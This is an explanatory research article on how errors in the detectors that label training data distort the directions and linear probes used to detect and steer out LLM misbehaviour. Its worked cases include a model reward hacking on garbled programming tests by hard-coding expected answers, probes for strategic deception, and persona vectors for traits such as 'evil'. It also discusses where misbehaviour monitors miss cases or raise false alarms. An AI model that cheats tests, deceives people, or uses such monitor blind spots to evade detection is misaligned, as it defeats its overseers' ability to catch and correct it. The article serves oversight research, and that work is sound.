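# How imperfect behaviour detectors contaminate the directions and probes derived from them

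## Directions, probes and the detectors that label their training data

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces output. Researchers read the activations to detect misbehaviour, such as deception or reward hacking (earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend), and sometimes alter them to suppress it. Two simple tools for this are directions and probes. A direction is a vector that points from the activations of ordinary examples towards those of examples showing the behaviour. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts from the activations whether the behaviour is present.

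Directions and probes both need labelled examples. The detector is whatever assigns the labels, which may be another language model, a rule, the outcome of a test, or a human reviewer. Detectors raise false alarms and miss cases, so some examples are mislabelled. The direction or probe may then capture something other than the target behaviour, which is the misbehaviour its makers had in mind.

In a typical case, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*) took 103 transcripts of the model Qwen3.5-27B working on programming tasks with deliberately garbled tests, which a program can pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. Qwen cheated successfully in 42 of them. A second language model, GLM-5, labelled each piece of about a sentence as hacking or not, and also marked "decline" pieces,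 in which Qwen turned down a hack. On 24 of the transcripts that ended in cheating, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the other pieces from that of the hacking pieces, did the same for the decline pieces, and used the difference between the two results as their hacking direction. They then subtracted this direction from Qwen's activations while it worked on 30 test tasks, twice each. The share of runs that ended in cheating fell from 27% to between 0% and 3%, depending on the strength of the subtraction, and Qwen still solved 70% to 77% of the ordinary versions of the problems, against 75% before.

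The direction was useful even though the labels behind it were flawed. The judge's hacking labels reached an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the passages it flagged only discussed a hack, and in some of those the model went on to reject it. Meek and colleagues ran a second round of judging to remove these before they trained a different kind of vector on the same labels. The judge's instructions also tied the decline label to giving up and submitting a failing solution, so subtracting the hacking direction pushed the model towards finishing its turn as well as away from cheating. Finishing the turn is a confounder, meaning a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but is not the target behaviour.

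### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. After every layer the token has an activation, which in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, is a list of 3,584 numbers. Researchers usually pick one layer and average the activations over the tokens of a passage, so each example becomes a single point in 3,584-dimensional space.

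Write *m*₁ for the mean activation of the flagged examples and *m*₀ for the mean of the unflagged ones. The difference-of-means direction is

*d* = *m*₁ − *m*₀.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the flagged examples are (3, 1) and (5, 1), their mean is (4, 1). If the unflagged examples are (1, 1) and (1, 3), their mean is (1, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the direction (3, −1), which mostly increases the first number and slightly decreases the second.

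The examples often come in contrastive pairs, such as one question with a bad answer and the same question with a good one. The average difference within pairs then equals the difference between the means of the two groups. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that adding this vector to the negative example of each pair brings it at least as close to its positive partner, in average squared distance, as adding any other fixed vector. In the paper's multiple-choice tests on seven behaviours, it also worked better than a vector taken from a trained classifier. The proof takes the positive and negative labels as given, so if a faulty detector supplied them, the mean difference is the best shift from the examples the detector passed to those it flagged.

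A logistic-regression probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation *h* and squeezes it into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is high on flagged examples and low on unflagged ones. A difference-of-means direction can be used similarly as a detector. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) uses both methods as baselines against reward hacking. For the difference-of-means detector, it measures how far an activation lies along the direction from the midpoint between the two means, then applies σ to the result. In the two-number example, with the direction scaled to length one, a new activation of (4, 2) scores 0.78, which puts it on the flagged side.

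Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) give the usual form, which replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*. A positive α strengthens the concept that the vector *v* represents, and a negative α weakens it. When they added a happiness vector to a model and asked it to comfort a woman whose dog had died, it called the loss "a very special and joyful occasion".

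The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three hacking transcripts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two innocent ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the hacking transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. Meek and colleagues chose to steer at layer 35 because the AUROC for separating hacking pieces from decline pieces was highest there. GLM-5 had also labelled those pieces, so that AUROC measures agreement with GLM-5's judgements.

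### Where the labels come from

An LLM judge is a language model that receives an example and a description of the behaviour, and returns a verdict or a score. Its accuracy varies considerably with the material. On the short programming-contest problems of *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, GPT-5 made one false accusation and missed no known hacks in clear cases, though many judges missed hacks on one problem that contained an incorrect test. Long transcripts are harder to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with the majority vote of three annotators on 200 runs of coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on whether an agent had tampered with its environment or exhausted its resources, but less on whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action across a long log.

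Researchers sometimes check one judge against another, but two judges can make the same mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. Each matched clear human labels in 19 of 25 cases, and when the two agreed, they matched the human label in 18 of 23. *BAITBENCH* treats this small sample as an audit of disagreements, so it provides little evidence about the judges' overall accuracy. It does show that high agreement between models is weak evidence that either is correct.

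Rule-based detectors cost less to run and are more predictable. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, and checks each response for an exact match with the hinted letter and, separately, with the correct one. A response that matches a wrong hint looks like a hack, but it could be an honest mistake, because with four options a random wrong guess lands on the hinted letter one time in three.

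Detectors based on test outcomes behave like rule-based ones. A program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones may special-case the visible tests, or it may have a bug that the visible tests don't cover.

Another approach is to tell the model to be honest in one half of the data and deceptive in the other, then label each response by the instruction, without checking whether the model followed it. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built one training set this way and another from simple role-playing scenarios. On more realistic tests, such as concealed insider trading, their probe reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses, but the researchers still judged it insufficient as a robust defence.

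Labels taken from instructions can be wrong in two ways. The model may not comply, so that a polite refusal gets the label "deceptive", or it may comply without showing the behaviour of interest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to make anyone believe something false, and that some prompts seem to change what the model takes to be true, so that an apparent lie is closer to an honest statement. They think the main bottleneck in this research is the lack of examples that anyone can label confidently. A more accurate judge would not remove this bottleneck, because the dispute is over what the correct label would be.

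Finally, the label can be which model wrote the text. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier monitor whose training labels recorded only whether a hacking variant or a control variant of a model had produced each transcript. These labels mark every innocent transcript from the hacking variant as misbehaviour, and any difference in style between the variants is a confounder.

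### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector's true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real cases of the behaviour that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of all other examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are real cases, and prevalence is the share of all examples that are real cases.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting nearly the full set of accuracy figures for a judge that selects training data. The judge keeps responses that express a given personality trait clearly enough. Against the consensus of four annotators on 100 responses, it had a true positive rate of 82%, a false positive rate of 37% and a precision of 79%, which together imply a prevalence of about 63%. Most of the wrongly kept responses were ambiguous; annotators assigned only 6% of all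 kept responses to the opposite trait. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a judge checking 224 agent transcripts for hallucinations had almost the same precision, 79.7%, so precision alone would not reveal that its true positive rate was higher, at 92.2%.

Precision also depends on prevalence, through the formula

precision = TPR × *q* / (TPR × *q* + FPR × (1 − *q*)),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and *q* is the prevalence. Take a detector that catches 90% of real cases and flags 5% of innocent ones. Among transcripts like those of Meek and colleagues, where 42 of 103 contain a successful hack, 93% of its flags would be correct. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in only 0.9% of transcripts when the prompt did not invite them. At that rate, 10,000 transcripts contain 90 real cases, and the same detector flags 81 of them along with about 496 innocent ones. Only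 14% of its flags are correct. This is a strong practical reason to collect training data by provoking the misbehaviour, even though provoked examples raise the doubts that Smith and colleagues describe.

These rates don't show which examples the detector gets wrong. A detector with a true positive rate of 82% might miss 18% of cases at random, or it might miss every case of one kind. The difference matters enough that these two patterns of error need separate names.

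Labelling errors are random if, among examples with the same true label, they are unrelated to the examples' other properties. For instance, a reviewer makes random errors if they accidentally press the wrong key for one transcript in fifty, regardless of what it contains.

A detector's errors are content-dependent if it mislabels some kinds of example more often than others with the same true label. GLM-5's false alarms in the opening case were content-dependent, because it was more likely to flag an innocent sentence if the sentence mentioned a hack.

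A partial detector catches only some forms of the target behaviour and labels the rest negative. For example, a check that counts only successful exploits labels every failed attempt at cheating as good behaviour. This is the most extreme kind of content-dependent error, because the true positive rate is zero for the forms the detector does not cover.

### An ordinary pipeline: persona vectors

This work routinely uses imperfect detectors. One of the most widely copied methods is the persona-vectors pipeline (Chen et al., 2025), which finds directions for character traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) reran the pipeline with small changes on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose intermediate training stages are public.

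To compute a persona vector, the researchers wrote two opposed instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it, each in five wordings. They combined these with 20 neutral questions to get 100 prompts for each side. One question involved finding a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and an evil response would be to return the wallet empty. GPT-4.1-mini scored every response from 0 to 100, once for whether it expressed the intended trait and once for coherence, and the researchers kept only responses that scored above 50 on both. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each kept response. The persona vector is the difference between the two sides' means.

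Other groups have used the same method with minor variations. *Persona Matters* (2026) applies the cut-off of 50 to both scores, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair only if the judge scores one response at 50 or above and the other below 50. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) scales the method up to 240 traits and requires the two sides to differ by at least 50 points.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that two human raters each agreed with the judge 91% of the time. However, the raters compared only pairs in which the judge had scored one response below 20 and the other above 70. These pairs are easy, and they provide no information about responses that score 45 or 55, where the cut-off decides what enters the average. Geng and colleagues included middling responses in their check and allowed the answer "hard to tell". Their judge agreed with the annotators 73% of the time, about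 as often as the annotators agreed with one another (76%). The two studies used different traits and questions, so the gap between 91% and 73% is only suggestive, but 91% probably overestimates agreement across the full range of responses that the filter has to sort.

Errors can enter before the judge scores any responses. Geng and colleagues found that simply instructing a model to show a trait often failed when the trait was harmful. For 18 of 54 morally loaded traits, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct produced fewer than ten usable responses at the harmful end. Also giving it a fictional character to play, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, eliminated the shortage, but meant that the direction was built from role-play. The pipeline in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) generates 2,400 responses per trait and filters them at a score of 50, but uses the unfiltered set if fewer than five survive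 on either side. This happened only for "evil", the trait of most interest to safety researchers, so its responses were labelled by the instruction alone, without filtering out those that disobeyed it.

The cut-off can also introduce errors. *Anatomy of Post-Training* instructs its judge to give a score of 50 or more to any response in which the trait is at least somewhat present, so weak examples count as much as strong ones in the average. Geng and colleagues tested stricter cut-offs and found that the relations between their trait directions barely changed. But all the responses in that test had already passed the original filter, and the same judge had scored them, so a consistent bias in the judge would have remained at every cut-off.

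The same limit applies to a control in which Moskvoretskii and colleagues shuffled the labels among the kept responses and recomputed the vectors. The shuffled vectors had almost no effect on the model's behaviour, while the real ones shifted the trait score three to ten times as far. The labels therefore carry information that an arbitrary split of the same text does not. But if the judge had been scoring a sinister tone instead of harmful intent, the real vectors would still have shifted the score further than the shuffled ones.

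## Theory: detector errors that are unrelated to content

If a detector's errors are random, the difference-of-means vector points in the right direction on average, but its length is wrong. Random errors also mean that researchers need more examples and a different threshold for the probe to raise an alarm. If the same detector supplies the test labels, a good probe looks worse than it is.

### The shrinkage factor

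The mean activation is μ₁ over all real cases of the target behaviour and μ₀ over all examples without it. Researchers want the direction μ₁ − μ₀, but they know only which examples the detector flagged.

Let *p* be the share of real cases among the flagged examples, which is the detector's precision. Let *q* be the share of real cases among the unflagged examples. (The precision formula in the previous section used *q* for prevalence, which is π from here on.) Because the errors are random, the real cases that the detector flags are a random sample of all real cases, so their expected mean is μ₁. The innocent examples that it flags are likewise a random sample of innocent examples, with expected mean μ₀. The flagged group mixes the two in the proportions *p* and 1 − *p*, and the unflagged group mixes them in the proportions *q* and 1 − *q*:

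*m*₁ = *p*μ₁ + (1 − *p*)μ₀

*m*₀ = *q*μ₁ + (1 − *q*)μ₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

*m*₁ − *m*₀ = (*p* − *q*)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The shrinkage factor is *p* − *q*. Suppose the true means are (4, 1) for real cases and (1, 2) for innocent ones, so the true direction is (3, −1). If *p* = 0.61 and *q* = 0.02, the flagged mean is (2.83, 1.39) and the unflagged mean is (1.06, 1.98). Their difference is (1.77, −0.59), which is 0.59 times (3, −1).

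Treating each group as a mixture is standard in the study of mislabelled data. *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' theorem to prove that this is valid for any number of classes. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) starts from the two mixtures and derives several of the results below.

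The factor can also be written in terms of the detector's error rates. If the detector flags a share *f* of all examples, then

*p* − *q* = π(1 − π)(TPR − FPR) / (*f*(1 − *f*)).

The factor is positive when the detector flags real cases at a higher rate than innocent ones. If the two rates are equal, the expected direction is zero, and if the rate is higher for innocent cases, the expected direction reverses.

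Contrastive pairs are simpler. A correctly labelled pair contributes the real example minus the innocent one, and a swapped pair contributes the same difference with the opposite sign. If a detector swaps a random fraction *e* of the pairs, the expected direction is (1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e* times the true one. Swapping one pair in ten gives a factor of 0.8, and swapping half gives zero. Experimenters can test this prediction by swapping pairs on purpose.

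In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) obtain the same factor for individual labels that flip with probability *e*. They multiply each activation by its label, +1 or −1, and average the products. With equal numbers of real and innocent examples, this average is half the difference of means, and flipping the labels multiplies it by 1 − 2*e*.

That simple formula does not apply to the difference of means when real cases are rare. Suppose 5% of examples are real and a detector mislabels a random 10% of both the real and the innocent examples. Among 10,000 examples, it flags 450 real cases and 950 innocent ones. The factor is then 0.32 instead of 0.8, so the effect of a 10% label error rate is hard to judge without knowing the prevalence.

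### Why false alarms cost more than misses

Two detectors scan a hypothetical set of 10,000 transcripts, of which 500 are real cases. The broad detector catches 60% of real cases and flags 2% of innocent transcripts. It therefore flags 300 real cases and 190 innocent ones, so *p* = 0.61. The 9,510 unflagged transcripts include the 200 real cases it misses, so *q* = 0.02. The shrinkage factor is 0.59.

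A cautious detector catches only 30% of real cases, but all 150 of its flags are correct, so *p* = 1. The 350 real cases it misses are among 9,850 unflagged transcripts, so *q* is only 0.04 and the factor is 0.96.

The cautious detector misses more cases but still gives a direction of almost full length, because the unflagged group is much larger than the flagged one. A few hundred missed cases barely move the mean of nearly 10,000 unflagged transcripts, whereas the broad detector's 190 false alarms make up more than a third of its flagged group.

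For any detector that does better than chance, *q* is smaller than the prevalence π, so the shrinkage factor lies between *p* − π and *p*. When the behaviour is rare, the factor is therefore almost equal to the detector's precision, *p*. Researchers who can check only one thing by hand should check a sample of the flagged examples.

| Prevalence | True positive rate | False positive rate | Shrinkage factor | Examples needed, relative to perfect labels | Measured AUROC of a perfect probe |
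|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 0.59 | 2.9 times | 0.80 |
| 5% | 30% | 0% | 0.96 | 1.1 times | 0.98 |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 0.32 | 10 times | 0.66 |
| 0.9% | 90% | 5% | 0.14 | 51 times | 0.57 |
| 41% | 90% | 5% | 0.86 | 1.4 times | 0.93 |

The last two rows of the table show the detector from the previous section applied to unprovoked and provoked misbehaviour. Its factor is six times as large for provoked misbehaviour.

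The loss of length matters little for steering, because researchers usually tune the strength of the intervention. With a factor of 0.59, they need a multiplier 1.7 times as large for the same effect. Comparing the raw lengths of directions for different behaviours is less safe, since one direction may be shorter only because its detector is less precise.

### How many more examples

The algebra so far assumes unlimited data. In a finite sample, chance differences between the two groups tilt the direction. This sampling noise does not shrink with the signal, so it tilts the direction more when the factor is smaller.

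Suppose that activations vary in the same way among real cases as among innocent examples, with covariance matrix Σ. If there are *n*₁ flagged and *n*₀ unflagged examples, the angle θ between the estimated and the true direction is roughly given by

tan²θ ≈ tr(Σ)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀) / ((*p* − *q*)²‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²),

where tr(Σ) is the total variance, summed over all the numbers in the activation. Mixing real and innocent examples within a group also adds variance, but only along the true direction, where it cannot cause a tilt. To keep the angle fixed while the factor falls, the sample has to grow in proportion to 1/(*p* − *q*)². Halving the factor quadruples the number of examples needed.

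Suppose each activation consists of 3,584 numbers, each with a variance of one and unrelated to the others, and the true means are ten units apart. At 5% prevalence, a perfect detector needs about 2,300 transcripts, of which it flags 113, to bring the direction within 30 degrees of the true one. For the same accuracy, the broad detector needs 323 flagged examples and the cautious detector needs 117.

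The cautious detector is less attractive when transcripts are scarce. It flags so few that it needs about 7,800 transcripts to collect its 117 examples, while the broad detector needs about 6,600. Random misses do little harm per flagged example, but they waste data. A cautious detector therefore suits a lab with millions of logged conversations better than a group that pays for every agent run.

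Menon and colleagues find a similar penalty for trained classifiers. They bound a classifier's excess balanced error, where balanced error is the average of its false positive rate and its miss rate. Their bound contains the multiplier 1/(*p* − *q*), so it loosens as the flagged and unflagged groups become more alike. Van Rooyen and Williamson study corrupted data more generally, to compare different kinds and help researchers decide which to acquire.

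Experiments show how much random label errors can reduce accuracy on small datasets. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) flipped training labels at random and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test data. On Heart, a medical dataset with 270 examples and 13 features, a logistic loss corrected for the noise reached 83% accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped, but only 57% with 40% flipped, barely better than always guessing the more common class. Going from 20% to 40% cuts 1 − 2*e* from 0.6 to 0.2, so training needs about nine times as many examples. On a benchmark with only two features, an ordinary support vector machine (a classifier that seeks the widest gap between classes) went from 90.8% accuracy with clean labels to 88.5% with 40% flipped. The datasets differ in more than their number of features, but the contrast is what the formula predicts.

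### Logistic-regression probes

A probe that outputs probabilities faces a further difficulty, because the detector's errors change the probabilities themselves. Let η(*h*) be the chance that an example with activation *h* is a real case. Natarajan and colleagues show that, when errors depend only on the true label, the chance that the detector flags the example is

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × η(*h*).

The chance of a flag rises linearly with η(*h*), so ranking examples by that chance also ranks them by their chance of being real. The two probabilities still differ, because the broad detector has only a 60% chance of flagging an example that is certain to be real, and the cautious detector has only a 30% chance.

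The threshold therefore has to move to (TPR + FPR)/2, the chance that the detector flags an example that is equally likely to be real or innocent. This is 0.31 for the broad detector and 0.15 for the cautious one. A probe that perfectly predicted the probability of the cautious detector's flags would never output more than 0.30, so it would never reach the usual threshold of 0.5, even though it ranked the examples perfectly.

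Menon and colleagues show that balanced error is essentially the only common measure that researchers can minimise on mislabelled data without knowing the error rates. To maximise ordinary accuracy, they need at least some of that information, unless the detector mislabels examples with and without the behaviour at the same rate, in which case the threshold stays at 0.5.

#### When the weights keep their direction

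The ranking result applies to the best possible prediction of the flags, which a logistic-regression probe cannot always produce. The probe's output approaches 1 for extreme activations, while the true chance of a flag levels off at the detector's true positive rate. The probe therefore fits a curve of the wrong shape, and it isn't obvious that its weights will still point in the right direction.

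They do if the activations of real and innocent examples follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) with different means and the same covariance. In that case, the log-odds that an example is real are a weighted sum of its activation's components plus a constant, *w*·*h* + *b*. Any activation then splits into a part fixed by *w*·*h* and a remainder that averages zero whatever the value of *w*·*h*. The remainder is unrelated to the true label and, since the detector's errors are random, to the flags too.

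Giving weight to the remainder only adds noise to a probe's score. The logistic loss is convex (it curves upwards), so this noise raises the average loss. The best probe therefore gives the remainder no weight, and its weights point along *w*, as they would with perfect labels. The argument also holds for other elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses, if the chance of misbehaviour depends only on *w*·*h*.

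Real activations need not be Gaussian or elliptical, and without such a condition the weights can be badly wrong. In 2010, Long and Servedio built a dataset on which a linear classifier trained with a logistic-type loss does no better than guessing after any amount of random label flipping. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested a version of this dataset with three distinct points and 800 training examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, a classifier trained with the hinge loss, the usual loss for support vector machines, misclassified 38% of clean test examples on average. A classifier whose direction was the average of label times activation made no errors, even with 40% flipped.

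The dataset is artificial and relies on the classifier having no constant term *b*, but the mechanism is more general. These losses grow with how confidently the classifier disagrees with a label, so a mislabelled example far from the boundary strongly affects the weights. In a difference of means, such an example counts no more than any other in the average. The gap also appeared on Iris, a small real dataset of flower measurements. With 30% of labels flipped, the hinge loss gave an error of 17%, against 2% for the averaged direction.

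Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, brings logistic regression and similar methods arbitrarily close to this averaged direction. If the activations are centred to a mean of zero, the averaged direction is also the difference-of-means direction. A heavily regularised probe therefore has much of the difference-of-means direction's tolerance for random errors.

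#### More dimensions than examples

Regularisation matters even more because activations often have more dimensions than there are training examples. A linear probe on 3,584 numbers can usually separate 500 examples perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. Without regularisation, logistic regression then fits every label, including the wrong ones, so the probe's direction partly reflects whatever happens to distinguish the mislabelled examples from the rest.

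*FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that deep networks can also memorise almost any labelling of their training data, and that memorising even a few wrong labels can harm their performance on new data. A probe's high training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the labels were good. Researchers can still choose the regularisation strength without clean labels, as Menon and colleagues did, by testing on held-out data labelled by the detector, because memorising random mistakes does not improve a probe's accuracy on new examples.

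#### An early result on thresholds

In 1966, Peter Lachenbruch examined the effect of mislabelled training data on linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA adjusts the difference of means for the spread of the data, then sets a threshold as if each labelled group were Gaussian. Lachenbruch showed that it tolerates random label flips when the two classes are equally common. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) proves that when the classes are not equally common, LDA almost always keeps making avoidable errors, however much mislabelled data it has.

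In their example, 10% of observations are positive, and the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at 1 and −1 on the horizontal axis. They flip 30% of the training labels. With perfect labels and unlimited data, LDA classifies an observation as positive when its horizontal coordinate exceeds 1.10, and its error rate is 7.0%. With the flipped labels, the boundary moves to 2.01 and the error rate rises to about 8.6%. The share of positives that LDA catches changes much more, falling from 46% to about 16%.

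The weights still point along the horizontal axis, so the ranking is unaffected and the AUROC against the true labels stays at 0.92. Only the threshold is wrong, and more mislabelled data would not correct it. A small set of reliable labels would let researchers set the threshold directly.

The difference-of-means detector has a similar weakness if its threshold is the midpoint between the two group means. The broad detector's labels put this midpoint only 32% of the way from the mean of the innocent examples to the mean of the real ones, instead of halfway, so innocent examples cross it more often. With the same labels, logistic regression flags too few examples, because its default threshold of 0.5 is too high. Two probes with identical directions can therefore behave quite differently if researchers keep the default thresholds.

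### Detectors that only miss cases

The cautious detector belongs to a problem that statisticians call positive-unlabelled learning. Each flagged example is definitely positive, and the unflagged ones are a mixture. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, study it under the assumption that the labelled positives are a completely random selection of all positives. If *c* is the share of positives that carry a label, then

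chance of being positive = chance of being labelled / *c*.

This is the straight-line formula above with the false positive rate set to zero and the true positive rate set to *c*. A classifier trained to tell labelled from unlabelled examples therefore ranks examples correctly, but its threshold should be 0.5 × *c* instead of 0.5.

Elkan and Noto estimate *c* by averaging the classifier's output over held-out labelled examples. In a simulation where the true value was 0.2, twenty such examples gave an estimate of 0.193. The method assumes that every labelled example is unmistakably positive, so it underestimates *c* if the classes overlap. It also requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate. Menon and colleagues warn that a linear logistic model can output values close to 1 whatever the true error rates are, which makes the method risky for ordinary probes.

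They also tested the approach on real protein data. The known positives were 2,453 records from a database of proteins that carry substances or signals across cell membranes. The unlabelled group was 4,906 records from a general protein database, among which an earlier manual search had found 348 positives. A classifier trained without knowledge of those 348 reached an AUROC of 0.9895, compared with 0.9912 for one trained with every label correct. Accuracy, which depends on the threshold, fell slightly more, from 96.0% to 95.0%.

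This was an easy case by the standards of misbehaviour detection. Only 7% of the unlabelled group were positive, so the shrinkage factor was 0.93. But the cautious detector in the worked example has a factor of 0.96, even though it misses 70% of real cases, because those missed cases are a small part of the unflagged group. Researchers can also compare flagged examples with a random sample of all examples instead of the unflagged group. Then *q* equals the prevalence, and at a prevalence of 5% the factor is 0.95.

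This theory depends mainly on the assumption of random selection. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that most positive-unlabelled data violates it, for example because people label the more obvious positives first. A misbehaviour detector that catches only blatant cases also violates it, because its errors depend on content.

### What random errors do to a measured AUROC

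Researchers often test a probe with labels from the same detector that labelled its training data. Random errors in the test labels lower the measured AUROC by a predictable amount. Let *A* be the probe's true AUROC, and suppose we draw one flagged and one unflagged example from the test set.

- With probability *p*(1 − *q*), the flagged example is real and the unflagged one is innocent, and the probe scores the flagged one higher with probability *A*.
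- With probability (1 − *p*)*q*, the flagged example is innocent and the unflagged one is real, and the probe scores the flagged one higher with probability 1 − *A*.
- Otherwise, both examples are of the same kind, and the flagged one scores higher half the time.

Adding these up gives the result that Menon and colleagues prove:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (*p* − *q*)(*A* − 0.5).

The gap between a probe's score and 0.5, the score expected from guessing, shrinks by the same factor as the direction. A perfect probe scores 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.80, on the broad detector's labels and 0.98 on the cautious detector's labels. The ranking of probes does not change, so researchers can still use noisy test labels to choose between probes or layers, given enough examples.

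Menon and colleagues checked that training on noisy labels lowers the true AUROC only slightly. On a dataset of spam emails, they trained a small neural network after flipping 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones, then tested it on correct labels. The AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.951. On MNIST, a larger dataset of handwritten digits, it fell from 0.991 to 0.988.

Dividing the measured AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the shrinkage factor gives the true AUROC's distance from 0.5. With the broad detector's labels, a measured AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a true value of about 0.92. This correction requires estimates of *p* and *q*, which researchers can get by checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged examples by hand. It also magnifies uncertainty, so a margin of error of 0.02 on the measured value becomes 0.034 on the corrected one.

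Precision needs a larger correction. In the worked example, the cautious detector flagged only 150 of the 500 real cases. A perfect probe would flag all 500, so its precision measured against the detector's labels would be 30%, while its true precision would be 100%. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct both kinds of measure when the proportions of real cases are known, even if some of the labelled positives are wrong.

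The AUROC formula can also be used to check the assumption that the detector's errors are random. With the broad detector's labels, no probe should have a measured AUROC above 0.80 on new examples, apart from chance variation. A measured AUROC of 0.90 would give a corrected value of 1.18, but AUROC can't exceed 1. Either the estimates of *p* and *q* are wrong, or the probe is predicting some of the detector's mistakes, which it can do only if those mistakes depend on the examples' content. A measured AUROC below 0.80 doesn't rule out the second explanation, since a mediocre probe that reproduces a few of the detector's mistakes can score the same as a better probe that reproduces none.

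## Theory: detector errors that depend on content

When a detector mislabels some kinds of example more often than others, the difference-of-means direction no longer points the right way on average. It equals the shortened true direction plus a bias term, a vector that reflects how the examples the detector flags differ from others with the same true label. More data does not remove the bias term, and the detector's labels alone cannot reveal it.

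### The bias term

If a detector's errors are random, the real cases it flags are a representative sample of all real cases. But if a judge detects hacks mainly when the model comments on them, such comments are overrepresented among the hacks it flags.

Let *g*₁ be the mean activation of the real cases the detector flags minus that of the real cases it misses. Let *g*₀ be the mean activation of the innocent examples it flags minus that of the innocent examples it passes. If the detector's errors are random, both differences are zero on average.

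The mean of all real cases is still μ₁, and the detector flags a share TPR of them. The flagged ones therefore have the mean μ₁ + (1 − TPR)*g*₁, and the missed ones have the mean μ₁ − TPR × *g*₁. Innocent examples split in the same way around μ₀, with FPR and *g*₀. Putting these four means into the mixtures from the previous section gives

*m*₁ − *m*₀ = (*p* − *q*)(μ₁ − μ₀) + *a*₁*g*₁ + *a*₀*g*₀,

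where

*a*₁ = *p*(1 − TPR) + *q* × TPR

*a*₀ = (1 − *p*)(1 − FPR) + (1 − *q*) × FPR.

The first part is the true direction times the shrinkage factor. The other two parts make up the bias term.

When errors depend on content, missed cases matter even if the behaviour is rare. The cautious detector from the previous section gave an almost perfect direction when its errors were random. Suppose instead that the 30% of real cases it catches are exactly those in which the model leaves a telltale comment, and that 30% of innocent transcripts contain a similar comment. Suppose also that a comment moves the activation twice as far as misbehaviour does, at right angles to it. The shrinkage factor is still 0.96, but *a*₁ is 0.71 and the bias term has a length of 1.42, so the direction is 56 degrees off. Checking the flagged examples by hand would not reveal the problem, because all 150 flags are correct.

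False alarms contribute to the direction through *g*₀. For the broad detector, *a*₀ is 0.40. If its false alarms are mostly passages that discuss a hack without carrying it out, as some of GLM-5's were, the direction has a substantial "discusses hacks" component.

False alarms can have a lot in common with real cases. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "horse", on the activations of an image classifier. For each concept, it collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly flagged and trained a second probe with them as the positive examples. None of the second probe's training images showed the concept, yet its average accuracy was 74%, against 81% for the first. The two directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Some of this overlap is automatic because the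 first probe picked out the images, so an LLM judge's false alarms need not lie as close to the real cases.

More data reduces only the sampling noise. Quadrupling the number of examples halves that noise, but *g*₁ and *g*₀ converge to their true values, which are not zero, so the estimate converges to the wrong direction. Directions computed separately on two halves of a large dataset will be nearly identical whether or not they are biased, so their agreement is not evidence against bias.

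Contrastive pairs offer some protection because both responses answer the same question. The question's contribution to the activations largely cancels out, but the contribution of a cue in the response itself does not.

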